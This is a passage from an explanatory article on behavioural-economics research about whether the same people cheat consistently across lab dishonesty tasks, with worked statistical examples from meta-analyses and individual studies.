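Journals have since retracted at least two of the papers that Gerlach and colleagues pooled, after doubts arose about the authenticity of the data. In 2021, *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, which reported that people cheat less if they sign a form at the top instead of at the bottom. The same researchers had already failed to replicate this result. Their 2012 paper supplied five of the 101 matrix conditions. In 2023, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2014 paper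 by Gino and Wiltermuth, which supplied one of the 163 coin-flip conditions.

These retractions make little difference to the average rates. The 101 matrix conditions that Gerlach and colleagues list have a simple average of 17.3 percent, or 17.0 percent without the five retracted ones. Gino co-authored the studies behind 68 of the 101 conditions, and Ariely co-authored those behind another eight. Co-authorship is not evidence that a study is unsound, and the other 25 conditions also show cheating, with an average of 20.6 percent. But that average is based on far fewer conditions, from 13 papers, and Gerlach and colleagues could not get the raw data for 48 of the 101 conditions.

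The pool also includes the Ten Commandments experiment, which failed to replicate. Its reminder condition has a standardized report of −11 percent, the only negative one among the matrix conditions. The 17 percent average excludes conditions with reminders, so this result does not affect it. The replication, which had about three quarters as many participants as all the matrix experiments in the pool combined, came too late to be included.

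### Why similar averages don't show that the same people cheat

Two tasks can have similar cheating rates whether or not the same people cheat on both, as in the earlier example of twenty people. If 100 people did both the die roll and the matrix task and cheated at the rates above, 52 would cheat on the die roll and 48 on the matrix task, but the number who cheated on both could be anywhere from 0 to 48.

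| People out of 100 who cheat in both tasks | Correlation between cheating in the two tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.92 |

The averages come from studies of different people, so nothing in them can tell us which row is closest to the truth.

Different average cheating rates across tasks don't show that individuals are inconsistent either, but they do limit how strongly two tasks can correlate. With the rates in the meta-analysis, the highest possible correlation is 0.63 to 0.68 for pairs that include the coin flip and 0.92 to 0.98 for the other pairs. A researcher comparing two tasks still needs the rates from their own participants, because rates vary widely within each task. In the die roll, standardized reports ranged from −33 percent, in a group of 12 nuns, to 81 percent.

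Direct comparisons of two tasks don't settle the question if different people do each task. Of the three that Gerlach and colleagues knew of, two gave opposite results:

| Study | Standardized report for luck | Standardized report for performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravert (2013) | 8% (57 people) | 41% (48 people) |
| Kajackaite (2018) | 49% (91 people) | 34% (95 people) |

These figures come from the meta-analysis's list of experiments. Its main text mistakenly swaps the two studies' results, reporting more dishonesty in the die roll for Gravert and in the matrix task for Kajackaite. In both studies, each participant did only one of the tasks. This design can show that one task leads to more cheating than the other, but not whether the people who cheated on one would also have cheated on the other.

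Comparing countries has the same limitation. Gerlach and colleagues point to one large study in which people from more corrupt countries claimed more in a die roll, and another in which corruption did not predict reports of coin flips. The coin-flip study had only 30 people per condition in each country, so luck alone would typically shift a group's standardized report by about 18 percentage points. The different results might therefore reflect either chance or a real difference between the tasks. Even if the same countries had high cheating rates in both tasks, different people within each country could be cheating in each one.

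### What the pooled data show about individuals

A meta-analysis can measure consistency only if it has at least two results from each person. Gerlach and colleagues included only experiments in which each person had a single chance to cheat, because people might learn from earlier rounds. Their data therefore cannot show how one person behaves over time.

Abeler and colleagues did include repeated tasks, but they had the raw data for only 54 of their 90 studies. They reconstructed the rest from published graphs and tables, which don't show which reports came from the same person. The Copenhagen study, which has some of the best data on individuals, is one of the reconstructed studies, so the pooled data don't link a student's 40 reports.

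Across 11 multi-round studies with 4,862 people, the average standardized report rose by only 0.001 per round, and people still passed up most of the possible gain in tasks with as many as 50 rounds. This shows that practice doesn't lead everyone in a group to lie every time. But a steady average could come from the same people lying throughout or from different people lying in each round.

In an appendix to the paper, Abeler and colleagues come closer to an answer by counting how often each person reported the better of two equally likely outcomes in repeated tasks. Only 3.6 percent of people reported it every time, and 6.7 percent reported it in more than 80 percent of rounds. An honest person has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of getting the better outcome every time, so nearly everyone in the 3.6 percent must have lied.

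If these people had told all the lies, the average standardized report would have been only about 0.04, but the average across all reports in the meta-analysis was 0.234. That figure includes other kinds of draws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the lies came from people who lied in some rounds and not in others. In Copenhagen, by contrast, about a fifth of the students cheated almost every time, so the share of people who always cheat evidently depends on the task or the group. They had only a one in six chance of winning honestly, and they may also have differed from other participants.

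These results concern repetitions of one task, and Abeler and colleagues do not give a correlation between a person's reports in different rounds or in different tasks. Some other pooled analyses use data on individuals for other purposes. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of group tasks, found that group members affect each other's behavior over time, so a person's later reports partly reflect what their partners did. Heck and colleagues pooled individual data from 16 studies with 5,002 people, but each person did only one cheating task.

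## Consistency across similar tasks

The meta-analyses do not compare the same people across different tasks, but *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025) does. It measured dishonesty in 1,916 people from varied backgrounds on three occasions, up to three years apart, using a mind game, a coin-toss task and a lottery task. In most cases it found strong consistency, with people who lied in one task likely to lie in another.

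These are structurally similar tasks. They pose the same choice (a profitable, untraceable false report with no identifiable victim) in different outward form.

### What the participants did

According to VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*, participants in the mind game wrote down a number from one to eight and then saw a random number from the same range on a screen. They were asked whether the two numbers matched, and earned two euros for answering yes and nothing for answering no. They knew that nobody would check.

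An honest person has only a one in eight chance of a match, so a claimed win is much stronger evidence of cheating here than in a coin flip. If 30 percent of people cheat, about 39 percent will claim a match, and two thirds of those claims will be false. In a single coin flip with the same cheating rate, fewer than a quarter of claimed wins are false.

The coin toss and the lottery also offered a bonus for a particular answer, and participants again knew that the experimenters could not check whether it was true. In all three tasks, significantly more people claimed a win than we would expect if everyone were honest, according to *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), a news item from the Max Planck Society, the German research organization where Thielmann works.

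Thielmann and colleagues also varied the amount at stake and the type of reward, which was either money or relief from tedious work. Someone who lies for two euros only because they are short of cash has no such reason to lie to get out of a chore, so changing the reward should make such people look inconsistent.

### Working out who cheated twice

Thielmann and colleagues developed a new statistical model to estimate consistency from these reports. Models of this kind extend the earlier method of counting people who report two losses. A person is either honest or dishonest in each task, but the researcher sees only a reported win or loss. With two tasks there are four kinds of people, and the probability of winning honestly determines how often each kind will give each pair of reports.

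For an eight-number mind game followed by a single coin flip, the probabilities are:

| Kind of person | Two wins | Win, then loss | Loss, then win | Two losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest in both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest only in the mind game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest only in the coin flip | 1/8 | 0 | 7/8 | 0 |
| Honest in both | 1/16 | 1/16 | 7/16 | 7/16 |

These probabilities are based on the assumptions that a dishonest person always claims a win, that an honest person always tells the truth, and that luck in one task is unrelated to luck in the other.

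Suppose 800 people do both tasks, and 262 report two wins, 48 report a win and then a loss, 294 report a loss and then a win, and 196 report two losses.

Only people who are honest in both tasks can report two losses, and 7 in 16 of them do. Since 196 people reported two losses, 448 must have been honest in both tasks. Those 448 also account for 28 of the 48 people who reported a win in the mind game and a loss in the coin flip. The other 20 were dishonest only in the mind game. Half of such people lose the coin flip, so there must be 40 of them in all. By the same reasoning, 112 people were dishonest only in the coin flip. The remaining 200 were dishonest in both.

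Of the people who cheated in the mind game, 83 percent also cheated in the coin flip, compared with 20 percent of those who were honest in the mind game. Cheating in the two tasks correlates at 0.60, although the reports themselves correlate at only 0.26.

Real counts include chance variation, so a researcher would normally use a computer to find the non-negative shares that make the observed reports most probable. To include personality, the researcher lets the probability of being dishonest depend on each person's questionnaire scores, as Heck and colleagues did for single tasks.

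With one report per task, this basic model has as many unknown shares as there are possible combinations of reports (four for two tasks, eight for three). Some set of shares will therefore usually fit the data perfectly even if the assumptions are false, so the researcher has to defend the assumptions on other grounds.

The assumption that nobody hides a win seems fairly safe, since nobody lied downward in Abeler and colleagues' recorded draws. But an otherwise honest winner might report a loss for fear of looking like a liar, particularly when wins are rare. If one in ten did, the calculation above would give about 500 people who were honest in both tasks instead of 448.

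Rerolling is probably a bigger problem. People who toss the coin again after a loss and report the better result will claim a win 75 percent of the time instead of 50. The model counts half of them as dishonest and half as honest. If the same people simply say yes in the mind game, they will appear inconsistent even though they cheat in both tasks. This error would make Thielmann and colleagues' estimates too low.

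Strong consistency also rules out the possibility that everyone is equally likely to lie, which a single report per person can't do.

Thielmann and colleagues' estimates for all three tasks together cover 796 people, which is enough to distinguish strong consistency from none. If 30 percent of 796 people cheated in the eight-number mind game and 30 percent in a coin flip, but cheating in one was unrelated to cheating in the other, the estimated correlation would usually fall within 0.18 of zero. If both tasks were as hard to win as the mind game, it would usually fall within 0.10 of zero.

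### What a third task adds

Different mixes of people can produce the same correlation between two tasks, so even a precisely estimated correlation can't show which mix is present. Suppose that 30 percent of people cheat in each task and that cheating in any two tasks correlates at 0.43. Half the people could never cheat while the other half cheat 60 percent of the time, or about 16 percent could always cheat while everyone else cheats about 17 percent of the time.

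In both groups, someone who cheats in one task has a 60 percent chance of cheating in the next, and someone who is honest has a 17 percent chance. The groups differ only when people do a third task:

| Out of 800 people | Half never cheat, half cheat 60 percent of the time | 16 percent always cheat, the rest cheat 17 percent of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat in all three tasks | 86 | 128 |
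| Honest in all three tasks | 426 | 384 |

The Max Planck Society's article sums up the study with the saying "once a liar, always a liar". That would be wrong about every liar in the group where half never cheat, and right about only some of the liars in the other group. In the same article, Thielmann says more cautiously that past behavior is a good source of information, but "there is no such thing as a perfect prediction".

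Thielmann and colleagues also tested whether two personality scores were related to cheating. Honesty-Humility, from the HEXACO personality questionnaire, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. The Dark Factor, also a questionnaire score, measures what aversive traits share, which is a tendency to pursue one's own benefit to the detriment of others and to hold beliefs that justify it. Both scores were related to dishonesty and to its consistency. People high in Honesty-Humility were far less likely to lie repeatedly, and people with higher Dark Factor scores tended to be more dishonest.

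Part of any link between personality and consistency could follow from the link between personality and dishonesty. Someone with a 10 percent chance of cheating on each of two occasions will do the same thing both times in 82 percent of cases, almost always by being honest, compared with 50 percent of cases for someone with a 50 percent chance of cheating. A trait that makes people cheat less can therefore make them more consistent without affecting consistency in any other way.

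### Whether similar tasks are a fair test

Trait theories predict that people will behave somewhat consistently in comparable situations, but not that everyone who lies about a coin toss will also cheat in an exam, where the risk, the reward and the people affected are all different. Thielmann argues that earlier researchers compared very different situations and concluded that lying depends mainly on the situation. On this view, weak correlations like those of Hartshorne and May are weak evidence against a trait of honesty, because the tests were not comparable enough.

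The theory would be circular if researchers called situations comparable only when people behaved consistently in them, because no result could then count against it. Thielmann and colleagues instead define comparability by the choice people face in a task, so behavior in their tasks could have turned out to be unrelated.

Doris and Harman doubt that people have broad moral traits, but they could accept strong consistency across these tasks. They already accepted that people have stable habits within one kind of situation, and three untraceable reports to researchers might well count as one kind. They could still deny that the consistency extends to lying to a colleague. The result is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that whether a person lies depends mostly on momentary circumstances, even when the underlying choice stays the same.

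A related objection is that the tasks may measure how people habitually treat such games. Some participants may think it is acceptable to claim an unearned bonus when nobody can check, and do so in every experiment, yet be scrupulous about their taxes. Others may suspect that researchers can trace their answers, and so report honestly each time out of caution. In these tasks, they would behave just like people who dislike lying.

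The time between occasions makes some versions of this objection less plausible, since few people would repeat an answer after up to three years just because they remembered giving it. The changes in reward also rule out a habit that applies only to small sums of money. A lasting belief about researchers or about unverifiable bonuses could still explain the consistency, since every task involved both. The link with Honesty-Humility is some evidence that the tasks measure more than such beliefs, because people who merely distrust researchers have no obvious reason to describe themselves as modest and sincere.

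Varying the size of the reward also made this a harder test of consistency. In *Does everyone have a price?* (2017), Hilbig and Thielmann suggested that when payoffs grow, some people lie more, some lie less and some don't change. If many people shifted in opposite directions, the correlation between tasks would fall. Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency, which suggests that such shifts were limited for the rewards they offered.

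Other experiments by the same researchers also support this. *Engel und Dämonen auf dem Boden der Tatsachen* ("angels and demons on the ground of facts"), their summary of a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), reports that incentives and the risk of sanctions affected how much people lied. Changing how useful a lie was to the participant did not significantly alter the link between lying and Honesty-Humility. A larger reward can therefore change the cheating rate while the same kinds of people remain the most likely to cheat. This evidence is indirect, because a stable link with a personality score doesn't require the same individuals to cheat each time.

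This evidence does not support the broadest readings of the study. VICE took it to mean that someone willing to skip the line at a grocery store would be willing to commit insider trading, but participants in the study did neither. Thielmann herself warns that one always has to be careful about generalizing from one situation to another.

### Whether dropout could explain the result

The three-task estimates include 796 people, about 42 percent of the sample. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024) analyzed two behavioral measures of dishonesty from 1,916 people, presumably the same sample. This suggests that everyone did at least two tasks and that the number falls to 796 only when all three are combined. The people with complete results may differ from the others.

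Cheaters may have been less likely to return, but this alone would have little effect on the correlation between occasions. Suppose that 40 percent of people cheat the first time, and that 60 percent of these cheaters and 20 percent of the honest people cheat the second time. The correlation is 0.41. If cheaters are half as likely as honest people to return, the correlation among those who return is 0.38. The first-occasion cheating rate is distorted more, falling from 40 percent in the full group to 25 percent among those who return.

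Dropout could create false consistency if people whose behavior would have changed were more likely to leave. Suppose half the people cheat on each of two occasions, and whether someone cheats on the first is unrelated to whether they cheat on the second. The people who return would show a correlation of 0.33 if those who would have switched between honesty and cheating were half as likely to return as those who would have done the same thing again. For a correlation of 0.8, they would have to be one ninth as likely.

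A difference that large is hard to explain. A smaller one is plausible, because people whose lives have changed a lot in three years, through a new job or money trouble, may be both harder to reach and more likely to behave differently. Dropout may therefore have inflated the consistency a little, but it probably didn't create it. Comparing the first reports of people who stayed and people who left would show whether cheaters dropped out more often, but not whether the people who left would have behaved differently the second time.

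### Persistence and escalation when a task repeats

Long gaps between occasions also help because, when people repeat a task within a short period, what they did the first time can affect what they do next, and cheating often increases.

In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, people played a mind game before and after a task that put them in either a creative or a rule-following frame of mind. Dishonesty rose markedly from the first game to the second. The researchers found no credible evidence that the increase depended on which task people did in between, so it seems to have come from playing again or from the passage of time during the session. The Zurich students who repeated the die roll also claimed more the second time.

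Cheating can escalate like this even if people keep the same order from least to most willing to cheat. If everyone who cheated in the first game cheats again and some of the honest players join them, the correlation will be below 1 only because the cheating rates differ. An increase in the average doesn't show whether this happened, since some people may have stopped cheating while a larger number started.

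One explanation for escalation is the "slippery slope", in which small lies make larger ones easier. Psychologists connect this with moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their moral standards to what they are doing. In its review of earlier research, *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists several conditions that may encourage it, including tiredness or depleted self-control, a sense of having suffered an injustice, and gradual rather than abrupt change. Drawing attention to self-interested actions and their consequences may discourage it. A participant whose temptation grows slightly each round might therefore end up telling a lie they would have refused to tell at the start. This is much less likely across three separate tasks spread over years.

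People may also react to their own behavior in the opposite way. According to self-licensing theory, someone who has just been honest may feel entitled to cheat a little. This would make people switch between honesty and cheating, which would lower the correlation between rounds even if each person's long-run cheat rate stayed the same.

Leisge and colleagues studied 63 people who did three tasks in which the experimenters could observe cheating. Dishonesty was relatively stable within individuals. The stable participants were either honest throughout (the "ethical type") or dishonest in every task (the "economical type"). Since cheating was observed, luck can't explain the pattern, but the sample is small. Honest and dishonest participants did not differ in Honesty-Humility. This is weak evidence against the link that Thielmann and colleagues found, because a modest difference could easily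 go undetected in a sample this size.

How often people cheat may also depend on how many chances they have left. *New study reveals when cheaters are most likely to cheat*, a news report (Harthorne, 2015), describes research in which more than 2,500 people had more than 25,000 opportunities to cheat. The odds that someone would cheat almost tripled near the end of a series of opportunities. If people cheated on 20 percent of earlier opportunities, for example, tripling the odds would raise that to about 43 percent on the last one.

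Abeler and colleagues found that the average standardized report rises by only 0.001 per round. This is good evidence against a large last-round effect in short tasks, but a long task could easily have one and still show a trend this flat. If reports stay flat until the final round and then jump, an average rise of 0.001 per round corresponds to a jump of only 0.02 in a ten-round task but 0.27 in a 40-round task.

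People have only one chance to cheat in a task with a single report, which could help explain why they claimed more in single-report tasks than in repeated ones in Abeler and colleagues' data. Two of the experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also had higher reports with one trial than with four, although the difference was not statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that one lucky result is easier to believe than four in a row.

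When participants swear an oath to be honest before they start, both truth-telling and lying can become more consistent over repeated reports. People may decide at the outset whether to keep the oath, instead of deciding again in each round. High consistency within a session can therefore come partly from how the experimenter presents the choice, even if participants' general honesty is no more stable than before.

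## Consistency across tasks that differ in kind

Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency across three tasks that pose the same choice. But a person who lies about a coin toss may act differently when the lie costs another player money, or when the lie is about their own skill. Few researchers have given the same people tasks of different kinds, and most who did were mainly studying something else.

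Four experiments come closest to showing whether the same people cheat on different kinds of tasks. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025, *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*) gave students a die-roll task and then a sender-receiver game. Ren (2020, *A Novel Methodological Approach to Measuring Cheating Behaviors*) compared the mind game with a question for which people graded their own answers. Duch, Laroze and Zakharov (2018, *Is Cheating a National Pastime?*) had people declare their income ten times before they rolled a die. Leisge and colleagues combined their picture puzzles with two physical tasks.

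| Study | People | Tasks, in order | Link between the tasks | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrighetto and colleagues | 378 students in Rome, half of them senders | Ten die rolls, then one message | No correlation reported | – |
| Ren | 544 online workers, about 160 of them in the comparison | Mind game, then a self-graded question three weeks later | 14 points more cheating among people who claimed a win in the mind game | 95% interval from −13 to 40 |
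| Duch and colleagues | 1,080 participants in the UK, Russia and Chile, only some of whom rolled the die | Ten income declarations, then one die roll | 65% of the biggest cheaters reported a six, against 35% of honest people | p < 0.0001 |
| Leisge and colleagues | 63 students in Germany | Picture puzzles, ball throwing, chin-up hold | Average correlation of about 0.05 for whether people overclaimed and 0.24 for how much | About ±0.14 for the lower figure, wider for the higher one |

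### A die roll and a message to another player

The Rome experiment is the only one of the four that used two of the standard tasks. All the students rolled a die in private ten times and earned the number they reported for one roll that a computer picked at random. They then played one round of the sender-receiver game, in which a successful lie gained the sender one unit of money and cost the receiver one. They got the instructions for each task only after finishing the one before, so they couldn't plan across tasks.

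Students over-reported high numbers on the die, and 37 percent of the senders lied. But Andrighetto and colleagues do not report whether the senders who lied had also claimed high rolls. They included both tasks to predict what people would do in a third game.

Their data could answer the question quite well. The average report was about 4.1, which is what we would see if a quarter of the students always claimed a six and the rest were honest. Two sets of ten rolls would then correlate at 0.84, compared with 0.35 for two single rolls. With 189 senders, the sample correlation would usually fall within about 0.14 of the true one, so we would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.3. The replication materials are public, so anyone could do the calculation.

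There is slight evidence that cheating in the two tasks is related. The students were in three groups, which would later play different versions of the third game, and one group was already less honest in both earlier tasks. Its average die report was 4.49, against 3.93 and 3.95 in the others, and 46 percent of its senders lied, against 30 and 35 percent. Andrighetto and colleagues attribute this to experience, because 36 percent of that group had taken part in more than five earlier experiments, compared with 5 and 11 percent of the others. If experienced participants cheat more in both tasks, cheating in one will correlate with cheating in the other. But group differences this large would add only about 0.05 to the correlation, and the differences in lying by senders could be due to chance.

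The third game, the "villain's dilemma", tests whether people who cheat the experimenter also cheat each other. In each of 30 rounds, a student could take a safe payment of 2 units or enter the game with a partner. The first player rolls a die and reports a number. The second player sees that report, rolls, and reports too. If the numbers match, each player earns that number. If the second report is one lower, the second player earns the sum of both numbers and the first gets nothing. Any other combination pays nothing. For example, if both players report six, they earn 6 each, but if the second player reports five instead, that player earns 11.

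Students who had claimed more in the individual die task were more likely to undercut their partner instead of matching. Each extra point in their average reported roll was associated with a 5.6 percentage point higher chance of undercutting. By that estimate, someone who always reported a six would undercut about 14 percentage points more often than someone who averaged 3.5, the expected average for honest reports. Undercutting happened in 31 to 39 percent of pairings, so the difference is noticeable but too small to reliably identify who would undercut.

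Lying as a sender did not predict undercutting, even though both take money from another student, while misreporting a private die roll takes it only from the experimenter. But the comparison is uneven, because the die measure comes from ten reports by every student and the message measure from one choice by half of them. Some truthful messages may also have been attempts to deceive, as Sutter found, and a third of the receivers in Rome did not follow the message they got. Students also undercut by reporting a die roll, so the link between undercutting and individual die rolls may partly be a link between two dice games.

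Neither measure predicted who would enter the villain's dilemma. Students chose to enter in 86.5 percent of decisions, which left little variation to predict. Andrighetto and colleagues estimated that 46 percent of the individual die reports were not fully honest. If we treat that as the share of people who cheated, the difference between the two rates would by itself limit the correlation with entry to about 0.37. Entering seems to indicate willingness to cheat, because two honest players would earn only 1.07 units each on average, less than the safe payment. But some honest students may have entered hoping that their partner would lie.

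### Grading one's own answer

In an undergraduate thesis, Ren got around people's wariness of being checked by asking two similar questions three weeks apart and letting some people grade themselves only the second time.

Both questions used the conjunction fallacy, a mistake people tend to repeat. In the second, people had to choose the more probable of two descriptions of a man named Tom. One described him as a high school math teacher, and the other as a math teacher and an active volunteer at the local zoo. The longer description can't be more probable, though it often seems so. Someone who got the first question wrong would probably get the second wrong too, so a claim to have got it right was suspicious.

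A computer graded both answers for a control group. Among people who got the first question wrong, 18 percent of the control group got the second one right. When a perfect score on the test paid a dollar, 74 percent of those who graded themselves said they got the second one right. The 56-point difference is inferred cheating, since a few of the self-graders must really have improved.

The same people had played the mind game in the first session for a bonus of 50 cents. Those who had claimed a win in that game cheated more on the self-graded question by an estimated 14 points (95 percent interval −13 to 40). Ren concluded that behavior on the two tasks did not seem to be highly correlated.

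The interval is too wide for that. Suppose 30 percent of people cheat in the mind game and all of them also cheat when grading their own answer, which is the strongest relation possible at those rates. The difference would still be only about 27 points, because some of the mind-game winners were just lucky and many people who reported a loss would cheat on the more tempting question. Both 27 points and zero are well inside the interval.

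This comparison includes only about 160 of the 544 workers. After three weeks, 438 returned, and the analysis left out the roughly one third of them who had the chance to cheat for a charity instead of for themselves, as well as everyone who had answered the first question correctly. About 67 of the remaining workers make up the honest baseline. The first 107 people in the control group mistakenly received a version with two identical descriptions of Tom, and only 56 of them came back to answer the correct version.

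### Hiding income and then rolling a die

Duch and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that some people cheat in two quite different tasks. In each of ten rounds, their participants earned money by adding two-digit numbers for one minute and then declared how much they had earned. The experimenters took a share of the declared amount, usually 10 to 30 percent, and divided it among the person's group of four. Anyone who declared nothing kept all their earnings and still got a share of what the others had paid in.

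The computer recorded the true earnings, so the experimenters could observe cheating directly. Cheating was also very stable within the task. Thirty-five percent of people declared nothing in at least eight of the ten rounds, 24 percent declared part of their income that often, and 20 percent declared all of it that often. Only 22 percent followed none of these patterns.

In some sessions, participants then rolled a die in private and earned more for a higher number. The income task differs from the die roll in almost every way that might matter: participants earn the money through effort, lying costs other participants something, and the experimenters can check whether someone lied.

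Of the people who had usually declared no income, 64.7 percent reported rolling a six, compared with 35.4 percent of those who had usually declared everything. After adjusting for people who actually rolled a six, about 58 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second would have claimed a six whatever they rolled.

If everyone had behaved the same way in both tasks, all the income hiders would have reported a six, and so would the 17 percent of honest declarers who rolled one by chance. The gap between the groups would then have been 83 percentage points, but it was 29. For two groups of about equal size, a 29-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between hiding income and reporting a six, or about 0.35 after correcting for sixes rolled by chance.

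Much of the inconsistency came from people who had been honest about their income. Of these 113 people, 70 reported rolling a five or a six, when about 38 would have rolled one by chance. Roughly 43 percent of those who rolled a four or lower must have falsely reported a five or a six. The 83 who had declared all their income in all ten rounds also reported more sixes than expected by chance.

An honest income declaration was a poor predictor of whether the same person would report a die roll honestly. Duch and colleagues suggest that honesty may depend on the situation more than they had expected, or that the income task may have made some participants look more honest than they were, because those participants feared detection or didn't want to take money from their group.

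The partial cheaters are harder to explain. Duch and colleagues expected them to tell small lies about the die as well, such as claiming a five. Instead, the 122 people who had usually hidden part of their income reported about the same numbers as the honest declarers. The groups were large enough that the study would almost certainly have detected a gap like the one between income hiders and honest declarers, but it could easily have missed a gap of ten points in the share of sixes.

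Differences between countries could account for part of the gap in the pooled result, but hardly all of it. In the UK, 52 percent of people usually declared nothing, compared with 12 percent in Chile. If British students also claimed more sixes for some unrelated reason, the two tasks would appear to agree even if nobody in either country was consistent. But to produce the whole gap, the share of sixes would have to be nearly 70 points higher in the UK than in Chile, with Russia halfway between, assuming the die sessions had the same mix of people as the whole study.

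A more serious doubt is whether the link has much to do with honesty. Before the income task, participants had divided a sum of money between themselves and a stranger. Of those who gave nothing, 80 percent later hid all their income, compared with 22 percent of those who gave something. They were also more likely to report rolling a six (65.8 percent compared with 38.5 percent). This 27-point gap is almost as large as the one between income hiders and honest declarers, even though dividing the money involved no lying. The results of the two cheating tasks may be linked partly because people who care a lot about the money cheat more in both.

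### Puzzles, throws and chin-ups

The 63 participants in Leisge and colleagues' experiment, mostly sports students, started with the picture puzzles. They then threw balls into a bucket from three meters away, in five blocks of ten throws, and wrote down their number of hits after each block. Finally, they held a chin-up position for as long as they could and reported the time. The experimenter left the room for the two physical tasks, while a hidden camera recorded the participants. They earned three cents for each difference or second they claimed and five cents for each hit they claimed.

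These tasks all involve skill, so they differ from one another less than a die-roll task differs from a message task. But they require different abilities, and people may care more about doing well in one than in another.

In the picture task, 37 people claimed to have found a difference where there was none. In the throwing task, 31 claimed too many hits, and in the chin-up task, 35 claimed too many seconds. If overclaiming in one task were unrelated to overclaiming in the others, we could predict how many people would overclaim in none, one, two or all three by multiplying the rates for the three tasks.

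| Tasks in which a person overclaimed | People | Expected if the tasks are unrelated, using the rates by task | Expected if the tasks are unrelated, using the rate implied by the counts of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| One | 28 | 21 | 24 |
| Two | 17 | 26 | 23 |
| Three | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Of the 63 people, 45 were between the top and bottom rows, and the numbers in those two rows are close to what chance would produce. If the same people overclaimed every time, nearly everyone would be in one of those two.

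The table needs two columns of expected numbers because the published counts are inconsistent. The counts by task add up to 103 cases of overclaiming (37 + 31 + 35), but the counts by person add up to only 92 (28 + 2 × 17 + 3 × 10). Leisge and colleagues may have used a stricter definition of dishonesty for the counts by person, but they don't mention one.

The average correlation between two tasks is about 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.14, estimated from the number of tasks on which each person overclaimed. The more often the same people overclaim, the more this number varies from person to person. Its variance was 0.82, compared with the 0.75 expected if the tasks were unrelated. Adding the 11 missing cases could change the estimate, but even if all of them belonged to people who had already overclaimed twice, the average correlation would rise only to about 0.28.

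A small sample is therefore not the main reason for the weak result, since very strong consistency would have been visible even in 63 people. Honest mistakes are a better explanation, because a single miscounted throw was enough to classify someone as dishonest. If 30 percent of people really cheated in every task, and honest mistakes raised the share who overclaimed in each to about half, the correlation would be 0.41, and about 20 people would have overclaimed in all three tasks instead of ten. But if only 15 percent really cheated and most overclaiming was accidental, perfect consistency among the real cheaters would produce a correlation of just 0.17, which this experiment couldn't reliably distinguish from zero.

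Small mistakes should affect the amounts people overclaimed less, and these amounts do agree somewhat better across tasks. Leisge and colleagues put the amounts from all three tasks on a common scale and measured how much each person's three scores varied around that person's own average. This variability would be about 0.66 if the tasks were unrelated and 0 if everyone kept exactly the same position in each. It averaged 0.501, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.24 between tasks.

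Another of their analyses gives the same figure. They fitted a statistical model that let people differ in how much they overclaimed overall. These lasting differences, including those related to gender and questionnaire scores, explained 24 percent of the variation. The rest depended on the task or on chance. The margin of error would run from about 0.1 to 0.4 if the scores were normally distributed, but most people overclaimed little and a few overclaimed a lot, so those few could shift the result considerably.

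Leisge and colleagues conclude that the extent of dishonesty is stable across tasks, but they base this on a nonsignificant result, which does not establish stability. They tested whether people's variability was significantly greater than 0.219, a value they chose to represent a small difference, and found that it was not (p = 0.705). In the average person, variability was more than twice that value.

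Their test, which uses ranks, also has trouble with data in which most people score close to zero. Suppose a random tenth of the group, drawn afresh for each task, cheated a lot and everyone else was honest. The correlation between tasks would be zero, so knowing who cheated in one task would not help predict who cheats in the next. Yet 73 percent of people would be honest in all three tasks and so have no variability. With 63 people, the test would again find nothing significant, and the group would be classed as stable.

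### The pairs that nobody has settled

Another approach is to measure the motives behind people's reports and test whether those motives predict behavior in several tasks. *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig, 2024) introduces a paid measure that separates each person's desire to be honest from their desire to look honest. The measure relies on what people intend to do, so their actual reports can stay private (Grundmann, Spantig and Schudy, *Heterogeneity in Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*). The researchers tested it on students and on a sample of the general population.

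Schudy and colleagues found that the measure predicts behavior in other commonly studied situations that allow dishonesty. This is evidence that something lasting in a person affects their behavior across tasks. It doesn't show that the same people cheat on any two of those tasks. A person who mainly wants to look honest might report truthfully whenever the experimenter can check, but lie about every private die roll. Both choices would be predictable, yet the person would be classified as honest on one task and as a cheater on the other.

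The four standard tasks form six pairs. The die roll and the coin flip are structurally similar, and the results from Thielmann and colleagues' three tasks probably apply to them too. For the other five pairs, there seems to be no published correlation from people who did both tasks:

| Pair | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Die roll and sender-receiver game | The Rome students did both, but the correlation is unreported |
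| Die roll and matrix task | Gravert and Kajackaite compared them, with different people in each task |
| Coin flip and matrix task | Ren's mind game and self-graded question |
| Coin flip and sender-receiver game | None |
| Matrix task and sender-receiver game | None |

Data for some of these pairs may already exist, since experimenters sometimes use two tasks to test whether a treatment affects honesty and report each result separately.

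A correlation between the matrix task and the sender-receiver game would be the easiest to interpret, because experimenters can observe individual cheating in both and the average cheating rates are almost equal. A low correlation would be hard to attribute to measurement unless honest mistakes were common in the matrix task.

Comparing the coin flip with the sender-receiver game would need more care. At the average rates in Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis, one toss and one message would correlate at only 0.31 even if everyone who cheated on the coin flip also lied as a sender. With ten tosses, the correlation would be 0.56 if cheaters claimed ten heads.

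## Why a person may cheat in one task and not in another

Many of the people who declared all their income in Duch and colleagues' experiment later falsely reported rolling a five or a six. This switch has several possible explanations. A person may follow a single rule that leads to cheating in some tasks but not in others, or each task may involve different motives. People may also fall into types that cheat in different ways, and cheating once may change what a person does next. These explanations predict different correlations between tasks.

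### The cost of lying and the cost of looking like a liar

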